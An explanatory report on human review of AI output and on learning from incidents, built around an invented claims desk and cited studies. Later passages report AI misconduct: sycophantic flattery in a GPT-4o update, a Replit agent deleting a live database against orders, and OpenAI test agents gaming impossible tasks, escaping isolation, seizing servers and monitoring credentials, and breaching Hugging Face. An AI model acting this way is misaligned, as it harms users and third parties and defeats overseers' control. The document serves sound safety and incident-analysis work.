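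A weaker check can be the better choice if it fails on different errors. If the second check misses 60% of errors, independently of the first, the joint miss rate is 40% × 60% = 24%, compared with 28% for the stronger but correlated check. So before paying for a more accurate monitor, the insurer should run it on errors that reviewers are known to have missed and see which ones it catches.

People and AI models seem to make similar mistakes, at least in forecasting. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, compared human forecasts with those of GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini. Human and AI errors had a correlation of 0.963 in the baseline comparison on ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events and data, and 0.216 on predictions about the results of 43 social-science experiments. Some of the correlation probably comes from the events themselves, since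 a surprising outcome makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The figures therefore don't show how far a reviewer's misses would overlap with a monitor's.

Byun and Wilder also tried to make the models err differently by changing their instructions, such as by telling them to reason like a contrarian. The correlation became negative in only one of 12 combinations of task and instruction. In that case, combining the forecasts reduced the average squared error by about 6% compared with the best use of the human forecasts alone. An insurer that asks the same model to "look for what others missed" may get a somewhat more independent check, but it shouldn't assume so.

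The theoretical part of their paper explains why the correlation between a person's errors and an AI's matters so much when the person doesn't know how good the AI is. They looked for a way to use the AI's advice that is guaranteed never to do worse on average than ignoring it, and sometimes does better. Such a method exists if the errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated and the advice is at least somewhat informative. If the errors are positively correlated, it exists only when the AI is informative enough, and the person's own judgement noisy enough, to outweigh their shared errors.

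People can also count the same evidence twice when they and an AI rely on the same source. Suppose a claim is equally likely to be valid or invalid until an adjuster's note raises the chance that it is valid to 80%. The AI has read only the same note and also reports 80%. A reviewer who treats the AI's report as new evidence would multiply odds of 4 to 1 by 4 to 1, get 16 to 1, and become 94% sure that the claim is valid, although the correct figure is still 80%. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) call this mistake correlation neglect in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*.

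In their model, whether AI advice helps depends on how much of the AI's information the person already has. When the overlap is small, advice helps even people who double-count. When the overlap is moderate, advice from a weak AI makes their decisions worse, and only a much better AI helps. When the overlap is large, the best arrangement is either the person alone or the AI alone. The model is theoretical, but Amin and colleagues cite a study in which giving radiologists AI predictions worsened diagnosis in some circumstances. For the insurer, this is another reason to have some checkers work from the claim documents without seeing the AI's draft.

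### Can there be too much human review?

Reviewers also change some right answers to wrong ones, which the break-even rule leaves out. Suppose reviewers at the invented desk wrongly change one in 200 correct drafts, and each mistake also costs $400. In year 2 these mistakes cost an average of $1.96 per claim, more than half of the $3.20 that review is worth. As the model improves, the benefit of review shrinks but the cost of these mistakes hardly changes, so they matter most when the AI is nearly always right.

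*Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (Aljumaily, Abed and Alseelawi, 2026) examines the same problem in network security. In its simulation, three layers of AI-assisted detectors raise alerts. Analysts review some of the alerts, and the system acts automatically on the rest. The analysts confirm 90% of real attacks and wrongly confirm 5% of false alarms. When the share of alerts they review rises from 12% to 100%, the false-alarm rate falls from 12.6% to 0.7%, but detection of real attacks also falls, from 97.1% to 88.5%, because analysts then dismiss a tenth of all the attacks the detectors found.

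Aljumaily and colleagues conclude that the best share of alerts to review lies between none and all, but their equations don't support this. Detection and false alarms both change linearly with the share reviewed, so if each missed attack and each false alarm has a fixed cost, the total cost changes linearly too. The cheapest choice is then to review either nothing or everything, as in Deming's rule. On their figures, where 2% of events are attacks, reviewing every alert is cheaper than reviewing none unless a missed attack costs nearly 70 times as much as a false alarm. This comparison leaves out the analysts' pay.

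An intermediate share could still be best for reasons the simulation omits. Analysts may get tired and make more mistakes as their load grows, or they may review the most doubtful alerts first, so each further review is worth less. Aljumaily and colleagues mention both as extensions. The simulation's parameters are illustrative, and it assumes that automatic responses always work, which makes human review look worse than it would in practice.

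How thoroughly a reviewer should check each item depends partly on how good they think the AI is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) models a worker with a fixed number of hours who sets up a project, lets the AI attempt it, and then chooses how long to review the result. Longer reviews rescue more failed attempts but leave time for fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI's ability correctly, they review less as it improves and complete more successful projects.

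A worker who overrates the AI reviews too little, so total output can fall even as the AI improves. In an invented example that follows their equations, setting up a project takes one hour, an hour of review corrects 63% of failed attempts, and the AI succeeds 26% of the time.

| What the worker does | Successful projects in 100 hours |
|---|---|
| Works without the AI | 32 |
| Uses the AI and judges it correctly | 37 |
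| Uses the AI but believes it is worthless | 36 |
| Uses the AI and believes it succeeds half the time | 26 |

The worker who overrates the AI stops reviewing and does worse than without it, while the one who thinks it worthless loses very little. Overrating isn't the more harmful mistake for every choice of numbers, but Qi and Wang prove that underrating the AI never makes output fall as the AI improves, whereas a large enough overestimate does over some range. Their model counts a failed project only as lost output. A wrong refusal at a claims desk does further harm, so cutting review too far there would be worse than the table shows.

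Qi and Wang recommend correcting workers' beliefs about the AI, particularly when workers overrate it. An insurer could do that cheaply by showing reviewers how often recent audits found the AI wrong, and on which kinds of claim. No one has tested Qi and Wang's model on real workers, although experiments on automation bias also suggest that the danger lies in overrating the AI.

### Review that also teaches

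A review can have value beyond catching an error, because the reviewer gets practice and the correction can help improve the AI. Heydari built a model for allocating scarce reviews when both happen. Four cases arrive in each of 30 periods, and every case goes through three stages, such as a technical assessment, a resource assessment and a compliance check. A case succeeds only if all three results are right. Each stage has its own AI and specialist, but there is time to review only one stage of one case per period.

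At first, each AI is wrong 40% of the time, and a specialist who reviews an error corrects it 40% of the time. Each review has a 25% chance of raising the specialist's correction rate, first to 65% and then to 90%. If the review corrects an error, the feedback has an 80% chance of reducing the AI's error rate, first to 25% and then to 10%. A review costs a twelfth of what a successful case is worth, and each period counts 3% less than the one before.

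The break-even rule would work badly here. At the start, a review has a 16% chance of correcting an error, and the correction helps only if the other two stages are right, which happens 36% of the time. The immediate gain is 0.16 × 0.36 = 0.058 of a successful case, less than the 0.083 needed to break even. An organisation that considered only immediate gains would never review anything, so nobody would learn, and it would finish with the equivalent of 17.3 successful cases, far fewer than if it had allocated reviews at random.

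| How the organisation allocates reviews in Heydari's model | Successful cases, after discounting and review costs |
|---|---|
| To a random stage each period | 26.30 |
| To each stage in turn | 26.60 |
| By the best schedule fixed in advance | 26.62 |
| By the best response to what people and AIs have learned so far | 29.15 |
| By a simple priority rule | 29.15 |

The adaptive method beats random allocation by about 11% and uses slightly fewer reviews. It also does better than a fixed schedule, because learning is partly random and a schedule written in advance can't adjust to how much each stage has improved. Suppose 20 periods remain, two stages have made no progress, and the third has a specialist at the highest level but an AI that is still wrong 40% of the time. The next review should go to the third stage, where a correction is most likely. If that AI's error rate has already fallen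 to 25%, the review should go to one of the other stages instead.

Heydari found the best method by computing every possible situation backwards from the last period, then looked for a pattern that staff could follow by hand. The resulting priority rule has three parts:

1. Review the stage whose AI is least accurate.
2. If there is a tie, choose the specialist who is most likely to correct an error.
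3. Stop when every AI has reached its best level. In the last period, review only if the immediate gain exceeds the cost.

This rule keeps 99.998% of the adaptive method's advantage over the best fixed schedule. It favours the weakest AI because a case succeeds only if all three stages do, so a good result at one stage is wasted if another fails. When Heydari let each stage's output count separately, the advantage over random allocation shrank from about 11% to under 3%. With five stages that all had to succeed, the advantage grew to 30%, though partly because few cases succeeded at the start.

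Nearly all of the advantage of adapting depends on the AI learning from corrections. When Heydari switched that learning off, adapting gained less than a thousandth of a case over the best fixed schedule. An insurer that rents a model from a supplier may have no way to feed its corrections back, in which case it would not get this advantage. It would first have to create a way to do this, for example by adding corrected cases to the instructions or reference material the model uses.

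The model's advice to stop reviewing applies less well to real organisations than the rest of its advice. It is correct within the model because, once every AI is wrong only 10% of the time, the best specialist's review gains at most 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.073 of a case, which is less than the review costs. But the model assumes no forgetting and no outside shocks, so specialists who stop reviewing keep their skill and AIs that have improved never get worse. It also assumes that the organisation always knows how good each person and AI is.

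None of this is safe to assume in a system that drifts. Once reviews stop, the specialists may lose the skill needed to resume them, and an update could raise one AI's error rate from 10% back to 25%. The share of successful cases would then fall from 73% to 61%, and without reviews the organisation might not notice. A more careful rule would keep a minimum number of random reviews and practice cases instead of stopping, and return to full review if these showed that the AI or the people had got worse. Heydari didn't test such a rule, so we don't know how large the minimum should be.

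### Where expected cost is a poor guide

All these calculations rest on expected cost, the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Expected cost works well for frequent losses of moderate size. A desk that lets through 120 errors a month at $400 each can budget $48,000 a month and won't be far wrong.

Expected cost alone is a poor guide to how much to spend on preventing rare catastrophes. Suppose there is a one in 1,000 chance each year that a fault makes the invented claims desk refuse thousands of valid claims after a flood, at a cost of $50 million. The expected cost is $50,000 a year, no more than the cost of reviewing every claim for one month. But a single $50 million loss would bankrupt the insurer, even though it could pay $50,000 every year indefinitely. The one in 1,000 figure is also little more than a guess. By the rule of three, confirming from experience that the chance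 is no higher would take about 3,000 years without such an event.

Errors of this kind also occur in clusters. The break-even rule treats each draft as a separate risk, but one bad update can produce the same mistake in thousands of drafts at once, and reviewers who miss it in the first draft will probably miss it in the rest. Average error and catch rates don't measure this clustering.

Expected cost also depends on whose costs are included. The $400 per error covers only the insurer's costs. Suppose an error also costs the family $1,000 on average, in borrowing, delay and distress. Counting both, a review in year 2 is worth 2% × 40% × $1,400 = $11.20 even at the lower catch rate, so reviewing every claim is worthwhile after all. Even for a low-score claim, the value of a review rises from $1.78 to $6.22, which is enough to justify it. An insurer that counts only its own costs can therefore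 conclude that review is wasteful when it is well worth having for everyone affected.

When the error rate is unknown, such as just after a model update or when the AI takes on a new kind of claim, the insurer can calculate how high it would have to be for review to pay for itself. At a 40% catch rate, this break-even rate is $5 ÷ (40% × $400), or about 3.1%. The insurer should keep reviewing until it can rule out a rate that high. About 100 careful re-checks without an error would be enough, but if the true rate is 2%, the auditors will probably find at least one error and would then need several hundred re-checks.

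### Fixed limits and gross disproportion

Safety regulators have long dealt with risks for which expected cost is a poor guide. One approach is to limit the risk, however much money an organisation would save by exceeding the limit. Britain's Health and Safety Executive, for example, has suggested that the highest tolerable yearly risk of death is about one in 1,000 for workers and one in 10,000 for members of the public who have the risk imposed on them.

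The insurer could set a limit of 100 escaped errors a month at 10,000 claims and then look for the cheapest way to meet it. Of the policies costed for year 2, only careful review of every claim would meet the limit. Careful review of the riskiest tenth is $13,000 a month cheaper but lets through 120 errors. A limit protects people who don't appear in the insurer's accounts, without requiring anyone to put a price on their harm. But somebody has to choose the number, and the limit is of little use if the organisation can't measure whether it is meeting it. A limit on the total number of errors, unlike one on the share of wrong decisions, also becomes stricter as the volume of claims grows.

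A limit alone gives no reason to do better than the limit. British safety law therefore also requires employers to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), a case about a miner who died when part of an underground roadway collapsed, the Court of Appeal explained that an employer must take a precaution unless the money, time and trouble it takes are grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. An employer must therefore take a precaution that costs slightly more than it saves, even though the break-even rule would count it as a waste.

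The court didn't say how large a disproportion must be to count as gross, so the insurer would have to choose a ratio and defend it. With a ratio of three, a $5 review would be justified if it prevented at least $1.67 of loss. Every claim in year 2 would then still need a review, because reviewing even a low-score claim prevents $1.78 of loss, counting only the insurer's own losses. With a ratio of two, the threshold would be $2.50, and the insurer could stop routine review of nine claims in ten if only its own losses counted. The choice of ratio therefore matters as much as any of the measurements, and the people who would save money from a lower ratio shouldn't be the only ones choosing it.

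## How does an organisation learn from incidents and near misses?

Suppose a clerk at the invented claims desk is about to post a refusal letter when she notices that the family had bought an add-on that covers its loss. If she corrects the letter without telling anyone, the family will get its money, but the AI will keep overlooking add-ons and the reviewers will keep missing these errors.

For the insurer to learn from this near miss, several people have to act in turn. The clerk reports what she saw. An investigator finds out why the AI left out the add-on and why the reviewer approved the draft. Someone recommends a remedy, such as listing every add-on beside the draft, and a manager pays for it and has it installed. Some months later, someone checks whether refusals that overlook an add-on have become rarer. If any of these people does nothing, most of the earlier work is wasted.

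### Where organisations lose the lesson

In *Critical Steps in Learning From Incidents*, Drupsteen, Groeneweg and Zwetsloot (2013) divided the learning process into 11 steps in four stages and asked Dutch safety professionals how well their organisations performed each step. They analysed answers from 303 people in seven sectors, including chemicals, construction and government.

| Stage | Share who said their organisation performs it well | Product of the shares so far |
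|---|---|---|
| Investigating and analysing | 65% | 65% |
| Planning a remedy | 60% | 39% |
| Carrying it out | 51% | 20% |
| Evaluating the result | 38% | 8% |

Drupsteen and colleagues multiplied the shares for the four stages because each stage depends on the one before, and concluded that organisations use less than 10% of their potential to learn. That figure is probably too low, because an organisation that investigates well is likely to plan well too. The share that performs all four stages well could be considerably higher than 8%, though no higher than 38%. The answers are also the opinions of safety professionals, who often run the investigations themselves.

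The decline from stage to stage is more useful than the final figure. Nearly all respondents (98%) said their organisation had a formal arrangement for reporting incidents, but only 53% said it had one for evaluating remedies. When asked to name the worst bottleneck, 20% chose evaluation and 19% chose reporting.

Drupsteen and colleagues also visited three companies to see what went wrong. Planned remedies got lost among all the others from investigations and audits. Staff seldom ranked them, so which ones went ahead depended on the time and money available. This favoured quick fixes over work on complicated underlying causes. When the companies evaluated a remedy, they usually checked only that someone had carried it out. The researchers found no case in which a company had checked whether a remedy prevented further incidents.

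Such a check can take fairly little work. Suppose the invented desk handles 10,000 claims a month, of which 1,000 involve an add-on, and reviewers wrongly approve 36 refusals that overlook the add-on. After introducing the list of add-ons, the insurer re-checks 100 of these 1,000 claims at random and finds no such error. If the list had made no difference, the chance of this result would be only about 3%. The list has therefore very probably helped, although a few such errors may still get through.

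### Getting people to report

Organisations need human reports as well as automated monitors. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud services that run generative AI, in which people reported 38.3% of the incidents and automated monitors detected the rest.

People are more willing to report their own mistakes if they don't expect punishment. The best-known example is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which the American space agency NASA has run since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send their reports to NASA, which has no power to discipline them and removes identifying details before it shares what they wrote. The Federal Aviation Administration, which does have that power, generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days. This protection doesn't cover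 crimes or accidents.

Who receives the report also matters. Macrae (2015) explains in *The problem with incident reporting* that an independent safety team that answers to the board typically runs an airline's reporting system. Hospital staff often report incidents to their own managers, who may soften bad news before passing it on or use it to discipline someone. At the claims desk, the clerk's manager may have set the pace at which the reviewer was working.

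A regulator that wants both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible may need a separate system for each. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviewed nine safety-critical industries and found that systems with both aims are rare, because people who expect a fine won't volunteer a report. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation employees.

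Voluntary reports can't show how often something happens, because the number of reports depends on both the number of events and the share that people report. Suppose the claims desk has 100 near misses in one month and staff report 10% of them, so managers receive ten reports. A year later, there are only 60 near misses in a month, but staff report half, so managers receive 30. Reports have tripled while near misses have fallen by 40%. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) points out that NASA warns that its own reports can't be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend. Managers can estimate frequency from a count only if they know the share reported. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated this share at 91% for collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft, but nobody knows it for most near misses.

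Rewards for accident-free periods make the counts even less reliable. Suppose the insurer pays each of ten reviewers $500 for every month in which nobody reports an escaped error. A single report then costs the team $5,000. The bonus might make reviewers slightly more careful, but it also gives them a reason to hide the errors they find. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration allows employers to reward injury-free periods only if they take adequate precautions to ensure that workers still feel free to report injuries. Rewarding people for reporting hazards and near misses is safer, provided the reward doesn't depend on the number of reports.

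### Many reports, little change

Macrae argues that hospitals copied the least important part of incident reporting from aviation, and that they collect too many reports and do too little with them. Airlines had been investigating serious incidents systematically for decades and used reports to decide what to investigate next, whereas hospitals mostly built forms, categories and databases. About a fifth of the 1.7 million incidents reported to the National Health Service's national system were patient falls, and another report of an ordinary fall seldom adds anything new. Repeated reports of the same kind of event show that staff are willing to report and that the organisation isn't learning.

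Macrae recommends asking for reports of serious, specific or surprising events, with another category for anything else that seems relevant to safety. He expects first reports to be incomplete and often wrong, so he would spend time investigating them instead of making the form longer. He would also hold managers responsible for the improvements they make, not for the number of incidents their staff report. The invented insurer might ask staff to report any claim refused because of an exclusion the customer had paid to remove, but not spelling mistakes in drafts, which would only take up the investigators' time.

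Williams, Cooper and Carson-Stevens (2015), in *Opportunities for incident reporting*, agreed that simply collecting more reports isn't desirable, but replied that large collections can still be useful. Their group had analysed more than 50,000 written reports from general practice. Macrae (2015), in *Author response*, accepted that such analysis can reveal the causes of common events and show which ones to investigate first. He objected that in many hospitals, collecting and analysing data takes attention away from working together to fix problems.

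The most concrete evidence for the defenders comes from Carson-Stevens, Donaldson and Sheikh (2018), in *The Rise of Patient Safety-II*. A Welsh health organisation used the group's methods to analyse reports of errors with drugs that prevent blood clots. Delayed discharges and complications fell after the improvement project that followed, and the work contributed to demands for a rule change across Wales. The article gives no figures for the improvement and describes such projects as exceptions. Carson-Stevens and colleagues also concede that there are few reliable ways to turn lessons from reports into a lasting reduction in risk.

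Other writers on healthcare mostly share Macrae's worry. *A Safety-II Perspective on Organisational Learning in Healthcare Organisations* compares the 4 million reports the British system had received since 2003 with the roughly 1.25 million in NASA's much older one, but finds little evidence that care had become safer. In *Understanding adverse incident responses in mental health care*, staff described investigation as an "industry" that left little time to act on its findings. Leistikow, Mulder and colleagues (2016), in *Learning from incidents in healthcare*, take up the same criticism and emphasise learning within each hospital more than national databases.

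Neither side has shown how much safer hospitals would be if they investigated fewer incidents more thoroughly. But a claims desk with one or two investigators can't look closely at hundreds of reports a month, so Macrae's advice to be selective suits it better. The insurer can still search its old reports for similar cases once its investigators have identified a possible cause.

### Looking past human error

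The reviewer who approved the wrong refusal made a mistake, but an investigation that stops there will probably end in a reminder to be careful. Investigators in safety-critical industries look for contributing factors, the conditions that made the mistake more likely or allowed it to do harm. Many hospitals use the London Protocol for this, which covers the task, the team, the management and the institutions outside the organisation.

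A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 shows the difference this makes. A self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car's human operator had been looking at her phone. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigated the crash, found her distraction to be the probable cause, but it also found contributing factors at every other level:

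- Task: the software didn't allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crossing, and it kept reclassifying Herzberg, so it failed to predict her path.
- Team: Uber had reduced the number of operators in each car from two to one, so nobody else was watching.
- Management: Uber had recordings of its operators but rarely reviewed them, and did too little to counter automation complacency.
- Regulator: Arizona did little to oversee the testing of automated vehicles.

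Dismissing the operator would have changed none of these. Macrae's later paper, *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems*, uses this crash to develop a framework for investigating autonomous systems. Besides the usual technical and organisational factors, the framework includes what people knew and assumed about the technology. A single crash can show that such factors exist, but not how much each contributes to accidents in general.

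Investigators also have to decide how far back to look. Vincent, Carthey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Safety analysis over time* that healthcare needs to rethink incident analysis because patients live longer, often with several illnesses. Harm may develop over a long course of care instead of in one event. A reviewer's habit of approving drafts unread can also take months to form, so an investigator who examines only the day of the wrong refusal would miss how the habit began.

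A remedy can correct a fault or change the assumption that allowed it. Drupsteen and colleagues call the first "single-loop" learning and the second "double-loop" learning. At the claims desk, listing the add-ons beside each draft corrects a fault. But if managers still take a fall in caught errors as a reason to cut checking, reviewers may miss some other kind of error after the next model update. Requiring a measured catch rate before anyone cuts review time would change that assumption. The three Dutch companies changed assumptions even less often than they corrected faults.

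### What AI makes harder to investigate

An investigator can usually examine a failed valve, but may not be able to reproduce an AI model's error by repeating the request, because software commonly selects the model's words partly at random. Suppose the model overlooks the add-on in one out of 20 drafts for the same claim. An investigator who repeats the request once has a 95% chance of seeing a correct draft, and might conclude that the reviewer introduced the error. The investigator would need about 60 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once.

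The model may also have changed since the incident. If a family appeals after three months and the supplier updates its model every month, the insurer may be unable to run the version that drafted the refusal. Testing the current version can show whether the problem remains, but not what caused it.

Asking the AI to explain its error cannot replace a record of what happened. Without access to the earlier session, the AI can only construct a plausible explanation from what the investigator tells it.

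Ordinary logs often leave out information that an investigator needs. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, recommend that companies keep records of the AI's activity, documentation of the system and information about its tools. Usually only the developer or the company using the AI has these, so it should attach them to its incident report or be ready to give them to investigators. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), on security incidents, stresses recording which tools an agent actually used and under whose identity. An agent can do damage by carrying out a dangerous instruction from an authorised user, and an investigator couldn't tell from a log of its actions alone where the instruction came from.

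The table combines recommendations from these papers and from Sidhu and colleagues with what an investigator would need to know about the reviewer.

| What to preserve | What an investigator can learn from it |
|---|---|
| Instructions, request, retrieved documents and stored memories | What information the AI received |
| The AI's output, any recorded reasoning and the reviewer's edits | Whether the AI or the reviewer introduced the error |
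| Model version and settings, with access to that version if possible | Whether the error happens again, and how often |
| Every use of a tool, in order, with inputs and results | Whether the agent misused a tool or the tool itself failed |
| Accounts and permissions used, and who delegated the task | Who authorised the action |
| Dated record of changes to the model, safeguards, procedures and staffing | What had changed before the incident |
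| What the reviewer saw, the time spent and that day's workload | Why the check failed |

Sidhu and colleagues add that the records should show any later tampering. They also warn that detailed logs put customers' privacy at risk, since outsiders can sometimes identify people even in anonymised data. An insurer therefore can't keep everything for ever. But if it deletes its logs after 30 days and most appeals arrive after 60, it will have destroyed the evidence before it learns of the error. It should keep logs for longer than errors usually take to detect, and staff should be able to stop the deletion of relevant records as soon as someone reports an incident.

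### The sycophantic GPT-4o update

OpenAI's account of a faulty update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, shows most of the chain in a real case. The update reached users on April 24 and 25, 2025, and made the model sycophantic. As well as flattering people, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI published its account on May 2.

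Before the release, OpenAI had run automated evaluations and tried the update on a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and none of the release tests measured it. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' vague unease against the good results, and it released the update.

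People had therefore noticed a problem and reported it before any harm occurred. OpenAI released the model anyway because it gave their report less weight than the figures. By Sunday, April 27, it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day.

According to OpenAI's early assessment, the cause was a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial alone but together weakened the main training signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. One of the changes trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This may also help explain why the trial with users did not reveal the problem. If people tend to like agreeable answers, their ratings will encourage sycophancy during training, and a trial that relies on their approval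 will miss the same problem.

Restoring the old version corrected the fault. OpenAI also said it would change the assumption behind its decision, which was that good figures should outweigh testers' impressions. Problems with a model's behaviour, including its personality and reliability, could now block a release even when the evidence was a matter of judgement and user trials looked good. The company promised to add evaluations of sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing and let some users comment on an early version. Its account explains the training and testing in some detail, but not who made the decision or what deadlines they faced, which an investigation of management would have covered.

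There is some evidence that the new evaluations had an effect. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the share of sycophantic answers to prompts designed to provoke them had fallen from 14.5% to less than 6%. But OpenAI ran this test itself and had also used a sycophancy score as a training signal for GPT-5, so the model may have improved more on that kind of test than in ordinary conversations. The figures also can't show whether the new decision rule works. Better evidence would be a case where OpenAI stopped a release because testers objected, even though the measurements looked good.

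### Learning from other organisations' incidents

An organisation that learns only from its own incidents will learn slowly about rare ones. Several public databases collect reports of AI harms, mainly from the news or volunteers. Wei and Heim point out that these databases have little industry support and often lack the information needed to learn from an incident.

Kumar and colleagues built a more specialised registry, covering AI agents. They gathered 602 candidate records from 17 kinds of source, merged duplicates and kept 487, each with a source and a supporting quotation. In one record, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database in July 2025, after being told repeatedly not to make any changes. An insurer reading this record could check whether its own AI has permission to delete claims, and add the answer to its hazard analysis.

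The registry can't show how often agents fail, because nobody knows how many agents ran without an incident. The share of records with real harm, 38%, is also a poor measure of risk. Real harm occurred in 179 of the 202 records of attacks or spontaneous failures in actual use, but in only five of the 285 records in which researchers disclosed or demonstrated a weakness. The overall share would therefore fall if researchers reported more weaknesses, even if agents were no safer.

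Kumar and colleagues suggest using the registry to find gaps in tests. They compared it with InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 test cases for agents in which an attacker always triggers the failure. The registry contains 92 safety failures that involved no attacker, like the one at Replit, so an agent could pass every InjecAgent test and still delete a database unprompted.

### What the law requires companies to report

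Only some AI companies have a legal duty to report incidents, and most of these duties apply to developers. The table shows the position in October 2026.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Developers | Without undue delay | Since August 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers, whom deployers must inform | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
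| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | From January 2027 |

The EU's duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, but the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others. The AI Act's separate rules on reporting incidents with high-risk systems will have little to cover until then. The Act's duty for general-purpose models covers those that pose what it calls systemic risk, and developers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. New York's rules start on January 1, 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE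 Act For Frontier AI Models* (April 2026).

Few near misses have to be reported under these laws. As Sidhu and colleagues explain, a "serious incident" under the AI Act requires harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights. California's definition of a "critical safety incident", which New York has adopted, also mostly requires harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The developer must report this even if nobody has been hurt, provided the deception materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

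In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) found that the EU and Californian rules assess incidents one at a time, so harms that are minor individually but serious in total may never trigger a report. EU rules for financial firms, by contrast, require them to combine related computer failures with the same root cause. The researchers applied a set of escalation criteria to ten incidents and variations on them, and compared those criteria with existing laws. They chose the ten incidents to cover different kinds of risk, so the exercise can reveal gaps in the rules but not how many incidents the rules miss.

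If the invented insurer wrongly refused 36 home insurance claims a month, it probably would not have to report this under any of these AI laws, though ordinary insurance law would still apply. Gomez and colleagues propose that for continuing harms, companies and regulators should agree on a tolerable level and act when the harm rises above it. The insurer could adopt this idea without waiting for a law, by opening an investigation whenever its estimate of escaped errors exceeds its limit of 100 a month, or whenever several reports suggest the same cause, even if no single error looks serious.

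## What did the AI laboratories' incidents of 2026 show about detection?

On July 11, 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's staff had seen several signs of trouble in May, June and early July that pointed to the same cause, but OpenAI didn't realise that its own agents were responsible until July 20, nine days after the break-in began.

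The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use software weaknesses. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 26, the company had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and relied on isolation to keep the agents off the internet. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the tasks were probably impossible, and many agents that couldn't solve theirs looked for ways to cheat.

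### From the first signs to the discovery

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| May 12–13 | Began leaving notes for one another on a shared OpenAI server | – |
| May 26 | Gained internet access they weren't supposed to have | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw an agent using the notes and the internet |
| June 26–27 | Took administrator control of the server | After an automated alert, responders traced the activity to the test, and on-call staff advised that it needn't stop |
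| July 4–6 | Overloaded the server until it failed | Responders found the takeover, shut the server down and rebuilt it with tighter restrictions |
| July 7–8 | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | OpenAI had restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems | Hugging Face cut off their access on July 13 |
| July 16–17 | – | Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether it had affected OpenAI's data |
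| July 19 | Took control of more of OpenAI's own systems | After another alert, OpenAI began shutting the test down |
| July 20 | – | OpenAI concluded that its agents had probably carried out the attack, and told Hugging Face |

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, and OpenAI needed Hugging Face's help to recognise its own role. OpenAI's investigators had found credentials among files the agents had stored. OpenAI discovered its involvement when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already done so (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). Hugging Face had also found the address of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. OpenAI (2026) published its first account the next day.

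Even after the alert on July 19, OpenAI's staff took about five and a half hours to begin stopping the test. In that time, agents took control of the machine running the server, created a new administrator account and obtained credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. A delay of that length would hardly matter at a claims desk, but here it allowed the agents to do much more damage.

### Why earlier alerts didn't stop the test

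The alert on June 27 worked as intended. Responders traced the activity to the right test and saw that agents were using the server as an improvised message board, but the on-call staff decided that the test could continue. The calculation of escaped errors counts every detected error as corrected, but this one wasn't. A better monitor wouldn't have helped unless someone had acted on its alerts.

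Eight days later, responders discovered that agents had taken over the server. They removed the agents' access and blocked the weaknesses the agents had used. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, but the leaders of the incident response didn't know about it or understand its importance. OpenAI restarted its tests, and agents escaped again through a different, previously unknown weakness.

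Stopping the test on June 27 might not have prevented the later attack, because the problem had begun in training. OpenAI reports that the research model had trained during the weeks when agents could use the message board and reach the internet. Some training tasks had also rewarded agents for getting answers in ways the company hadn't intended. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs and found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. An undetected error during training can therefore teach the model to repeat the behaviour, as well as causing immediate harm.

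OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It doesn't say which signal should have stopped the test, and it is still reviewing how it handles such incidents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The outside investigators, METR (which evaluates AI models) and Redwood Research (an AI safety organisation), agreed with OpenAI to examine how the agents behaved between June 26 and July 13. The agreement excluded the early signs in May, the discovery on July 19, and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and investigation. Their report therefore can't explain why the company let the test continue in June.

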